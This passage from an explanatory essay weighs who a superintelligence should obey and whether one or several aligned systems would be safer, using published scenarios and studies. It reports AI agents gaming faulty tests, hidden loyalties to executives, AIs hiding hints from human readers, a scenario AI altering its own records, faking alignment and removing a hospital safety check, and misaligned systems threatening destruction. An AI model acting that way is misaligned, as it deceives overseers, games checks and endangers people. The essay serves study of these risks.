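where a is the chance that the system is aligned, t is the chance that a misaligned system causes a disaster, and m is the chance that people cause one with an aligned system. Better alignment lowers the total as long as t is larger than m. Suppose t is 80% and m is 20%. Raising a from 50% to 90% then cuts the total risk from 50% to 26%, but misuse grows from a fifth of the remaining risk to more than two thirds.

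### One person, a company or a government

The simplest aim for the system is to obey one person. It is then always clear whose orders are final, and a lab can check the system's obedience fairly directly. But if the system is strong enough to protect the world from every rival, obeying one person also makes that person a dictator.

A company's governance rules may still leave one person or a small group in control of the superintelligence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that, by default, either the CEO or the company's governance structure will control a privately built AGI. A CEO who formally answers to a board could outwit it, make a deal with its members and the largest shareholders, or ignore them once the company has AGI. Even if the board keeps control, the largest shareholders will hold the power, and they probably represent a small fraction of society. Boards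 exist to oversee a business, and nobody has tested them as a way of governing political power.

Governments have more legitimacy, and democracy is the best method people have tried for controlling political power. But a lab can't align a system with "the government" without deciding what happens when a president, a parliament and a court disagree. If the system puts the president's orders first, the parliament and the court keep their authority only while the president respects it. Not everyone wants limits on a leader's power. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strongman or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an international AGI project.

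Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He suggested "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, which he said would take years. The commentary *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* finds this inconsistent, because Amodei has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as the following year.

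### The law or a written constitution

Cotra would instead require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it difficult for anyone, including the CEO, to secretly train a model to do otherwise, and a third party would check. She argues that police and armies may come to depend on a single company's AI, and if that AI puts the company first, the state is in effect relying on foreign double agents. She would also like companies to sell whatever models they use internally.

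The law has advantages as a target. It already exists, it covers an enormous number of situations, and people can change it through a process that most of them accept. Aiming for it would also rule out many crude power grabs, because most countries forbid overthrowing the government.

It is less effective against a takeover that stays within the rules or rewrites them. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The government had already arrested many opposition deputies, so the act's validity is debatable, but officials and judges treated it as law. An AI that deferred to them would have treated it as law too. There are also more routine problems. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) asks how much legal risk an AI should accept, and what it should do when it lacks the context to judge whether an order is legal.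 A system active in many countries also needs to know whose law applies. And a superintelligence that has to stop a foreign lab may have no legal authority to do so, one of the difficulties for lawful defenders described in the previous section.

A written constitution, such as the one Anthropic trains Claude on, can go beyond the law. It can require a system to refuse to help anyone seize power, even if the request is technically legal and comes from the company that built the system. But somebody has to write the constitution, interpret it and amend it. Forethought expects the most obvious arrangement to give the project's governing board the final say wherever the text is unclear or needs to change. The board could then remove any limits the constitution places on it.

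Public involvement could make such a text more legitimate. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project once asked around 1,000 Americans to help update Claude's constitution. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* calls this little more than market research, because the company decides what to do with the answers and nobody asked the participants whether to build the technology at all. Amodei has said that representative governments might eventually have input, but that he wouldn't involve them today because legislation is so slow. A fast takeoff would give legislatures much less time to act.

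### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), tries to avoid giving any existing person or institution final authority. The AI would work out what people would want under better conditions and act on what they would agree on.

Coherent extrapolated volition starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that serves Fred's volition gives him box B. The AI then extrapolates, predicting what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had grown up further together with other people. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to consider how uncertain its prediction is, how much a person's extrapolated wishes contradict each other, and how hard it would be to explain the result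 to the person as they are now.

The AI then combines the results and acts where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few strongly conflict. It needs less agreement to leave something alone than to interfere, and it leaves everything else to ordinary people. If people's extrapolated wishes favour a different procedure, the AI switches to that one, because CEV is meant to be a starting point rather than a permanent government.

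Nobody has a strong reason to fight over who builds such a system, because its programmers' wishes count no more than anyone else's. People can also be wrong about morality without making the error permanent. In 1700, a system might have preserved slavery if it had followed most Europeans' stated wishes instead of what they would have wanted after learning more.

One objection is that people's wishes may conflict. Three people might, after all that extra thinking, rank three futures differently: settling space quickly (S), developing Earth slowly (E), and returning most of the planet to wilderness (W). If the first ranks them S, E, W, the second E, W, S, and the third W, S, E, then a majority prefers S to E, E to W, and W to S, so each future loses to another. CEV would take no action on this question, and if most questions are like this one, it would do very little. It might still prevent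 catastrophes, since almost everyone would presumably want that.

The results may also depend on choices hidden in the procedure. People who learn history before meeting their neighbours might end up with different values from people who do it the other way round. Someone has to decide what counts as knowing more or as growing up together, and a small bias in those decisions could determine the outcome. The result is also hard to check, because by design it may shock the people whose values it is meant to reflect. Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the predicted result and veto it, but that person would then hold a good deal of power. He later described CEV as too complicated for the first powerful AI anyone builds, which is the AI that Bradshaw's scenario relies on.

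CEV also lacks consent in the ordinary sense, since nobody votes for it or can vote it out. A similar issue became public in November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a clash over whether people should step aside for superintelligent systems. Axios's sources said the view that people should step aside was common inside Anthropic. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he shared it. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argued that autocracy would be wrong even if autocrats made better decisions, and that the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) separates this issue from how much work machines should do on their own.

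Defenders of CEV can say that it, unlike an autocrat, serves people's own wishes, but an autocrat can claim the same, and in both cases people have to take the claim on trust. A more modest version would have the AI publish its best guess about what people would want, with its reasons, and let them decide. Amodei has similarly suggested using AI to help citizens find common ground. Letting people decide would be slower than CEV and would lose some of its benefits if they ignored good advice.

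### Those with no vote

Bradshaw promised the good future to shrimp as well as people, but none of these targets guarantees it. The targets would treat animals and future people roughly as follows.

| What the system follows | Animals | Future people |
|---|---|---|
| One person's orders | Depends on that person's sympathies | Depends on how much that person cares about the world after them |
| A company's rules | Matter if staff, customers or shareholders care | Matter mainly as future customers |
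| A government's orders | Rely on voters who care about them | Rely on today's voters, who also bear the costs |
| The law | Laws against cruelty, usually with wide exceptions for farming | Few rights that a court will enforce |
| A written constitution | Whatever its writers include | Whatever its writers include, possibly for a very long time |
| CEV of living humans | As much as better-informed humans would care | As much as better-informed humans would care |

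Letting more people vote would do little to change this. Forethought points out that even a perfect global democracy would leave out most beings whose interests matter, because most of them will live in the future and others are animals or possibly digital minds. Future people and animals depend on what voters and lawmakers choose to do for them. Germany, for instance, amended its constitution in 1994 to require the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, and added animals in 2002.

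CEV could include animals directly, but it's hard to say what a shrimp would want if it knew more and thought faster, because a shrimp changed that much would hardly be a shrimp. Including future people is also difficult, because which people will exist depends on what the AI does. If digital minds count equally, somebody could change the result by making a billion copies of one. It may be easier to write a few protections into the system's rules, such as a ban on creating suffering minds, than to represent every being that might need them.

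### The first AGI project as a world government

These choices matter much more if one project ends up running the world. Forethought thinks this could happen without anyone planning it. The project has to decide what its AGI will follow, and by default its governing board keeps final authority over that system and its successors. If a large intelligence explosion then turns the AGI into a superintelligence, the project may have a decisive strategic advantage unless somebody quickly stops it. The project might automate over 99% of the economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, prevent rival superintelligences and take control of resources in space.

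At that point the project decides what happens next, including whether to publish the system or hand it to elected leaders. For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country today earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

The argument depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast, lasts a long time and happens mostly inside one project. Forethought says it holds its conclusions weakly, and admits that bottlenecks might slow progress or competitors might catch up. Today's labs still depend on outside suppliers for chips and computing power. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's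 AI computing power. A lab that fell out with its suppliers could keep the chips it had, but it would struggle to get many more until its AI had built new factories.

Forethought thinks a private company's project is the least likely to become a world government. The company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take control once the company is plainly becoming too powerful. A government project doesn't face this obstacle at home, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shares the weights. A coalition of governments is harder to pressure, since it would have more force, fewer outside enemies and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. Forethought still prefers a coalition, because it thinks a coalition's project is less likely to become an autocracy.

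The argument that a company is unlikely to take over depends on how well informed the government is. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate the company's pace. If a government learned of an intelligence explosion three months after it began, its army might already be unable to do without the company. The company also might not need to overpower the government if it could reach an agreement with the government's leader.

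### How a small group could take power

In *These Parchment Barriers*, a post on a blog he runs at OpenAI, Dean Ball argues that political power rests on soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, who can all refuse to cooperate. He fears that states will be able to use force without willing soldiers and raise revenue from data centres instead of people's work. Ordinary people would then have much less bargaining power.

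Dictators have an extra reason to want control of a superintelligence. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that they have usually had to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, because a brilliant general is also well placed to lead a coup. AI might let them watch their subordinates more closely or replace them, but a dictator who replaced everyone with AI would still have to trust the AI. Gunitsky begins with a story by Stanisław Lem about a robot king who kills his ministers and family, then extends himself through his whole capital until nobody is left to betray him. When he falls asleep, his own dreams start plotting against him.

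Forethought's report on coups identifies three developments that would make it easier for a few people, or even one, to seize power in an established democracy. One is that AI workers and soldiers may be loyal to an institution's leader instead of the institution. This could happen without a conspiracy. Forethought imagines an army that buys robots during a crisis and has them follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. For most of history, people who refused illegal orders were an important check on their leaders, but the robots might obey such orders.

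Another danger is hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve the public but secretly serves an executive at the company that made it. This would be very difficult with today's models, because many people would have to take part and someone would probably notice. Once AI does most of the development, fewer people will be able to notice. Inspectors might also miss the problem if their own AI is much weaker than the one they're inspecting. A system with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to its successors.

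The last is exclusive access to the most capable systems. If everyone has roughly equal AI, people can keep each other in check. But companies already use models internally for months before release, and they will have good safety reasons to keep dangerous abilities private. Their chief executives may be able to exempt themselves from these restrictions. Employees who now use the best models may lose that access when their jobs are automated. A few people could then have far better advice on strategy, persuasion and weapons than everyone else combined, and outsiders might not know.

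These dangers add to each other. Exclusive access makes hidden loyalties easier to create, and a secretly loyal system can give its real master good advice and everyone else bad advice. People who attempt a coup with AI also make misalignment more dangerous, because they get rid of the humans who could have checked the AI. If the system has only been pretending to be loyal, it may let them win and then take power for itself. So m and t in the formula above can't be completely separate.

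Forethought recommends training systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and sharing capabilities with several independent groups. It also says that armies should buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A determined president could remove some of these safeguards, but most leaders have reason to support them in advance, since none can be sure of ending up in charge.

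### How likely is it?

The most explicit estimate comes from *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which a writer posting as nonplus (2026) published in Forethought's newsletter that November. It gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

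Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through the leaders of AI companies add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government. Forethought gave the same reason for doubting that a company would become a world government, so the two judgments aren't independent evidence.

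Nonplus describes these numbers as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. The model can make the guesses consistent with each other but not accurate, and there are no past superintelligences to compare them with.

The 23% also can't be converted directly into a probability for Bradshaw's fourth condition, that the power is used well, because it would include control by ten kind people and exclude control by a cruel parliament of 300. The figure covers worlds with several competing labs or a slow takeoff as well as worlds with a single winner. If one lab is already far ahead, the risk is presumably higher, and a larger share of it probably comes from that lab's leaders or from a government that takes over the lab.

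### The Oversight Committee

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, alignment works, but a small group still ends up with the power. The government extends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. After the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, researchers eventually align Safer-4, a superintelligence which the committee controls. The members use it mostly for good. The economy booms, and the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a settlement.

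The technical result is about as good as anyone could hope for, but the committee's right to make these decisions is doubtful. Voters elected the President, but not to decide humanity's future with a company's executives. No legislature defined the committee's powers, and people in other countries had no say. If the members had chosen to keep most of the benefits for themselves, Safer-4 would presumably have helped them. It's easy to see why Kokotajlo's group later said this path leads to a permanent "techno-oligarchy".

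The committee is still better than one ruler. Suppose each of ten members has a 10% chance of being willing to join a power grab, independently of the others. The chance that at least six are willing is about 0.015%, compared with 10% for a single ruler. But members of a real committee aren't independent. They may belong to the same party, owe their positions to the same person, or take advice from the same AI. If one person can control six votes, the risk goes back up to 10%.

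Size also matters for representation, which Forethought measures in factors of ten, on the grounds that a wider range of people brings more moral diversity. Going from one person to a hundred million is therefore eight steps, and a committee of ten is one step from a dictatorship and seven short of a large democracy. This scale gives little weight to including the last few billion people, but it does show how far a committee is from representing the public.

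A legislature could have given the committee limited powers, fixed terms and a duty to publish its decisions, with a court able to overrule it. Safer-4 could have refused orders outside those limits. Writing these rules would have taken time the committee didn't think it had, so they need to exist before the emergency.

### Lock-in and interim rules

People can usually correct a bad choice of government later, because dictators grow old, their supporters desert them, and their successors change course. Lock-in makes a state of affairs practically impossible to change. Forethought warns that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by using AI to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future.

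Small changes in a regime's yearly chance of falling make a large difference to how long it is likely to last. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 34 years. If AI police and soldiers cut that yearly chance to 0.01%, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. A good government could last just as long, which is why some people want to lock in good values while they can, though they would have to be very sure that those values were right.

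Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call alignment static if a system's goals match its group's current goals, and dynamic if they keep matching as the group changes its mind. A powerful system with static alignment could preserve the moral mistakes people held when it was built. Dynamic alignment lets people correct those mistakes, but it also makes the system more useful to whoever controls it, because it will follow each new stage of a long plan.

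Forethought therefore wants any AGI project to start with rules that are explicitly temporary. The members would sign a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the countries behind the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Designing a government for a world with superintelligence is very hard, and people would probably do it better after more thought and with the AI's help.

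Waiting has a risk of its own, because the interim rulers may refuse to leave. Let q₁ be the chance that permanent rules written today turn out well, q₂ the chance for rules written later, and x the chance that the interim rulers keep power and use it badly. Waiting is better if

(1 − x)q₂ > q₁

If q₁ is 50% and q₂ is 80%, waiting is worthwhile if x is below 37.5%. The agreement has to keep x low even after the project becomes stronger than any court or foreign army that might enforce it. One way is to train the superintelligence to stop taking orders from the interim board on the agreed date. That only works if nobody, including the board, can retrain it before then, which also means nobody can correct it if its alignment turns out to be wrong.

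## Would several aligned systems be safer than one?

When a single superintelligence runs the world, nobody outside it can correct it if it turns out to be misaligned or its owners refuse to give up power. Several superintelligences of similar strength might keep each other in check, but building more of them also raises the chance that at least one is bad and adds more owners who might fight. Which arrangement is safer depends largely on whether the systems tend to fail together and whether the good ones can contain a bad one.

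### The case for one

Independent powers can get stuck in situations that all of them dislike. Besides arms races, Bostrom gives the example of a race to colonise space, in which each group burns through resources to get there first. He cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson that predicts this outcome unless a singleton prevents it. Bostrom also worries that one state or small group might get superintelligence first and take an enormous share of everything. A singleton set up beforehand could divide the benefits more fairly.

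Competition may also weaken the values that people build into their AIs. AIs are very easy to copy and can pass on new abilities as software, much as bacteria exchange DNA, so a large population of them could evolve very quickly. Those that use some of their resources to look after people would grow more slowly than those that use everything for growth, so good alignment at the start might not last.

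Suppose that 99% of AIs spend something on people, and that this makes them multiply 2% less per generation than the selfish 1%. The selfish ones become the majority after about 228 generations. At a human generation of 25 years, that takes 5,700 years. If an AI generation lasts a day, it takes less than eight months. This shift might do little harm at first, while the solar system has plenty of unclaimed resources and everyone can grow. Once resources run short, people who live on their investments would depend on much smarter competitors to respect their property forever.

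Some alignment researchers conclude that a single aligned system would be best and a small number of systems second best. The gap may be fairly small. Evolution requires variation, so a company that runs a million identical copies of one system, and checks that they stay identical, prevents them from evolving. Selection pressure arises when companies alter the copies for different jobs and keep whichever earn the most. Three very profitable companies can afford to give up some of those earnings for safety, while thousands of firms with thin margins can't. A few superintelligences could also agree to stop this selection entirely, provided they did so while the ones that care about people still held most of the power.

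Other people distrust any plan that looks this far ahead, and would rather deal with problems as they arise than create a central authority that nobody can escape. They argue that someone who saw the first steam engines in 1712 could not have foreseen radio, nuclear weapons and the internet, and that a detailed plan for all of it would probably have made things worse. The comparison is a good reason to doubt detailed designs for a perfect singleton. It is weaker support for dealing with problems as they arise, because the people of 1712 had centuries to correct their mistakes.

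### The case for many

Bostrom himself recognises that the main danger of a singleton is that if it goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. When a single state ruins its economy, others can overtake it, some of its people can leave, and its neighbours' success may inspire reformers. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, take in its people or inspire reform. A singleton might reduce this danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it, but only if it were already good.

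The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam, who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, fears concentrated power more than widespread AI. Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI* that a world with many different models has no single point of failure, since a weakness in one doesn't expose everyone. He thinks several competing companies are much safer than one, and would like developers to use their AIs to check one another's. He compares AI to the printing press, which Pope Alexander VI wanted to control in 1501 because it could spread evils as well as useful books.

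Naam also says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. A superintelligence that can protect the world from every rival could presumably pose that risk if it went wrong, so his argument is stronger for the AI of 2026 than for the systems in Bradshaw's scenario.

A balance between powerful systems needs rules, and Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* finds a model for them in the US Constitution. Its framers gave each office only the power its work required and set institutions against each other, rather than rely on officials wanting the right things. This made government slower but tyranny harder. Similar rules might work for AIs, because a small player among many has a reason to uphold a system that lets it trade with the others. The difficulty is keeping every player small, since a superintelligence that could beat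 all the others combined would no longer need their cooperation.

Rapid growth might make peace easier to keep. Eric Drexler has long argued that rivals have less reason to fight when all of them can become vastly richer. In *Paretotopian goal alignment* (2024), he applies this argument even to resources where one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose two powers have 1 unit of resources each, and AI will raise the total to 2,000. If they share equally, each gets 1,000. If they fight, the winner gets 2,000 and the loser stays at 1. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same amount. Sharing is then worth 3 such increases, winning 3.3 and losing 0, so fighting makes sense only with a better than 91% chance of victory.

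That result assumes that each extra unit of resources matters less than the last. If every unit matters equally, fighting makes sense at about a 50% chance of victory. People usually behave as if extra resources matter less, at least with their own money. But an AI that wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with something would value every unit equally, so abundance might do little to keep it peaceful.

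Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a more tentative reason to spread power. Many people care a little about things that benefit everyone, but each would rather spend their own money on themselves. If they all agree to contribute, they can all be better off by their own standards. Spreading power widely creates more opportunities for such agreements, but people would also need to get better at making them, and a world of many powers that can't cooperate would lose most of the benefit.

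### What three systems do to the odds

If failures are independent, building several superintelligences instead of one raises the chance that at least one is misaligned but lowers the chance that all of them are. Suppose three labs each build a superintelligence, and each system independently has a 20% chance of being misaligned. At least one system is misaligned with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. At least two are misaligned with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. All three are misaligned with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%.

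Compared with one system, three systems more than double the risk if a single bad one is enough for disaster, but cut it roughly in half if the two good ones can always contain a bad one. That benefit disappears if the systems always fail together. The table's middle column covers a case where the systems all succeed or all fail together half the time and are independent otherwise.

| Misaligned systems | Independent failures | Partly shared failures | Completely shared failures |
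|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 48.8% | 34.4% | 20% |
| At least two | 10.4% | 15.2% | 20% |
| All three | 0.8% | 10.4% | 20% |

Containment will probably work some of the time. Let p be the chance that each system is misaligned and d the chance that two aligned systems contain a misaligned one. If two misaligned systems always cause a disaster, three systems are safer than one when

d > (2 − p) / (3(1 − p))

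For three systems to be safer than one, containment has to work more than about 68% of the time when p is 5%, 75% when p is 20%, and about 89% when p is 40%. Once p reaches 50%, three systems can't be safer than one, however good containment is. Shared failures like those in the table don't change these thresholds, but they shrink the difference in safety between one system and three. A balance of several systems therefore works best when alignment is already fairly reliable, and is a poor remedy when alignment mostly fails.

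The example also assumes that each lab is as careful as a single lab would be. If competition raises each system's chance of misalignment from 20% to 30%, at least two of the three systems are misaligned 21.6% of the time. Three labs in a race would then be slightly riskier than one careful lab, even with perfect containment.

### Failing together

Advanced AIs will probably be alike. Training a system costs far more than running another copy, so most organisations will rent or buy an existing one. Those that do train their own will probably copy whatever has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. The first good system will also help to build its successors, which may inherit its faults. On this view, superintelligences that exist at the same time will usually be nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned, which removes most of the benefit of having several.

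Critics of this view point out that systems with the same basic design can be trained very differently for different jobs. Even consecutive models from one company can behave differently, as OpenAI's Sol and Astra did on safety research. Similar methods make shared failures more likely, but they don't make failures perfectly correlated.

Systems that start out independent can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete honestly. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated anyway.

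Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that a cheat also shows others how to pass the test, which would explain why rejecting cheats doesn't fully stop them.

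Cheating spread through larger groups too. Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds when honest agents stayed silent.

Most of these agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the experiments mainly show what can happen in a group without much variety. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That favours building a coalition from systems with different origins. It doesn't prove that one company's models are always more honest, and Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

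The bad habit may also be fairly shallow. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who hadn't. The difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second problem. Cheating on a programming test is also very different from helping a rival AI take over the world. Still, the results undermine the assumption that the three systems' failures will stay independent once the systems work together.

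### What a coalition would need

A coalition of aligned superintelligences probably needs at least the following:

- roughly equal power
- different origins
- honest reports on each other
- commitments that the members can verify
- no way to gain by breaking the agreement
- people who stay in charge of them

Some of these requirements conflict. Labs often keep up with each other by copying methods, hiring each other's staff or training on each other's outputs. This helps equalise their power but also gives their systems the same faults. Governments could pay some labs to use different training methods and graders, though those labs might fall behind. A slower pace would help because a lead of a few months would matter less. Kokotajlo's group wants a slowdown in which "multiple companies across multiple countries" develop the technology gradually, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

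Equal power also requires more than equal votes. Two aligned systems with a tenth of the world's chips might not be able to contain a misaligned system that controls the rest. The advantage they need depends on the offence-defence balance.

Honest reports work best when they come early. In Vaid's experiments, after a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted. Having more than one witness also helped. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated after no warning, 12 after one and 2 after two. A coalition should therefore let its members object before anyone relies on a system's work. It should also give them a way to reverse a decision, since adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

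The systems might also work together to hide things from people. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad news about Microsoft that it wasn't supposed to reveal, but was free to discuss the weather. When asked about the company's shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A human reader would have missed the hint, but another AI understood it and gave investment advice based on it. Systems with similar training might find communicating this way especially easy, but similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation. People are very similar and still fight, and two identical AIs may want the same resources for different owners.

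Verification is hard for a related reason. A lab could prove a lot about its system by letting rivals inspect the weights, but the rivals might steal them. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* therefore calls for technology that gives each party good reason to trust an agreement without exposing its secrets. Vaid recommends that a system accept agents' code only after it passes tests the agents can't see. Treaty inspectors could similarly run checks that no member can prepare for.

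Even with good inspections, two members of a coalition of three could gain by attacking the third. Suppose the three are equally powerful and each gets a third of all resources. Two attackers would each get half if they won and nothing if they lost. If they value every unit of resources equally, attacking is worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds two thirds. With two thirds of the power, they may well think their chance is that high. To prevent such an attack, the agreement has to keep each member able to seriously damage any pair that attacks it, or give the members good reason to expect that the winners would then turn on each other.

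Keeping people in charge may be the hardest part. Rodriguez writes, in introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, that a handful of superintelligent systems would effectively control armies, information and the shape of civilisation. People could use one system to check another's answers, but the checks would be worthless if all the systems were misaligned. If all the systems were aligned, each might still serve a different company or president. The owners could then make a deal at everyone else's expense, much as companies sometimes divide up a market.

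### Two imagined coalitions

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* describes an agreement between two superintelligences. By July 2028, the American system Safer-4 is aligned, but its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to be. DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China, and asks for a deal. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space because it and its owners are stronger. DeepCent-2 gets the rest, with a few per cent extra for letting the Americans replace China's government.

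In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the two systems don't trust each other, so they design a third AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. It has one overriding aim, which no later order or retraining can change. Factories then make chips that can run only treaty-abiding AI, and both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither can gain by stopping halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most chips on both sides are running the new AI, a country that wants to attack has to defeat its own machines first.

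This is a clever solution to the verification problem, but the people involved have very little control over it. China's leaders learn only about a decoy treaty that seems to give both countries what they want. Safer-4 tells the whole story to the White House but not to the public. Two years later, China's AI helps bring down its government in a bloodless coup, and elections follow. China's leaders never agreed to this outcome, though readers may like it.

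The AI Futures Project used Consensus-1 again in its January 2026 scenario, which starts from a closer race. OpenBrain leads two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by only a month. Competition makes all three release powerful models early. One of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from a hospital's medication system and four patients die, which makes the public and the government take the danger more seriously. Elaris keeps its model's reasoning readable for longer than the other two companies do, and later uses NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned, unlike OpenBrain's Agent-4.

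In this scenario, having several labs helps because one of them makes a different choice and succeeds. The scenario's author, identified only as Steven, admits that this reflects his being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. He is unsure whether variety helps overall, since it makes both aligned and misaligned systems more likely to appear.

The scenario also includes the kind of mutual checking that Naam wants. The government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other for a week. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against people, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and draws attention to everything suspicious about Elara-3. Human experts can't be sure which to believe, but they judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President shuts it down. By then China has stolen a copy of Agent-4, with Agent-4's secret help, and China's own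 misaligned AI has begun working with the copy.

Agent-4 next releases its weights publicly and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen governments start using it, and it gains access to their weapons, sometimes by hacking. By December 2027, Agent-4 and the Chinese system, now called Deep-2, estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, and they expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon. They therefore threaten enormous destruction and offer a deal. Deep-2 would get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 and its human allies the remaining quarter, while Elara-3 would keep Earth.

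Two misaligned systems face one aligned system. Elara-3's side is stronger because it has far more computing power, but it gets the smaller share because it wants to avoid deaths and is unwilling to risk everything, while its opponents will accept a large risk of destruction for a chance at the whole universe. Drexler's point about abundance applies to only one side. The example suggests that good values can be a disadvantage in bargaining, even for the side that would probably win a war.

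How bad the settlement is depends on what people want from the future. A quarter of space is more than anyone alive could use. Someone who values the future in proportion to the number of happy lives in it would consider losing the other three quarters a catastrophe, though still much better than extinction.

The bargain is also fragile. Until the new chips are ready, the countries have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and either side could still break the agreement. Kokotajlo finds this scenario a bit too fast and too optimistic, and thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or the world might have gone to war. Steven first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, though he isn't sure whether those problems reflect the world or only his imagination.

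### Is a treaty with an enforcer a singleton?

Consensus-1 comes very close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton. In the January scenario, systems that began as rivals create it and end up under its authority. It runs on most of the world's AI chips, enforces a speed limit on AI development and decides who may use which part of space. Nobody is strong enough to remove it. It may leave most of daily life alone, but so could Bostrom's machine singleton.

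A coalition could become a singleton even without a central AI. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code could spread because its followers give each other preferential treatment, so once enough people adopt it, everyone else does better by joining. A treaty against dangerous AI might work the same way if its members shared chips, medicines and other technology only with each other.

An ordinary arms treaty is different because its members can usually withdraw and it leaves most other matters to them. A coalition of superintelligences could be as loose, but a member could then leave and build something dangerous. The more reliably the coalition prevents that, the more it has to monitor and overrule its members, and the closer it gets to being a singleton. Bostrom thought in 2005 that life from Earth would more likely than not end up with one, partly because human organisation has already grown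 from bands and chiefdoms to nations and international bodies.

A singleton that several parties build together might still be better than one built by a single lab. More people would have a say in its rules, and its designers could check each other's work. But once most of the world's chips run the same enforcer, everyone depends on that one system again. Even the AIs in the January scenario aren't entirely sure they have given Consensus-1 the goals they agreed on.

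The parties could reduce this risk by building three enforcers separately and requiring two of them to agree before acting. If each had an independent 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least two were flawed would be about 0.7%. If the same AI designed all three, they might share a flaw, and that chance could be as high as 5%.

They would also have to decide whether anyone can change the treaty. Consensus-1 is useful to AIs that don't trust each other because no later order can override it, but that also prevents people from correcting its terms. If a majority of members could amend the agreement, the rest would be less secure. A weaker member might accept that risk if it kept enough chips of its own to deter the others from breaking the deal.

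## Could many countries own and govern one superintelligence together?

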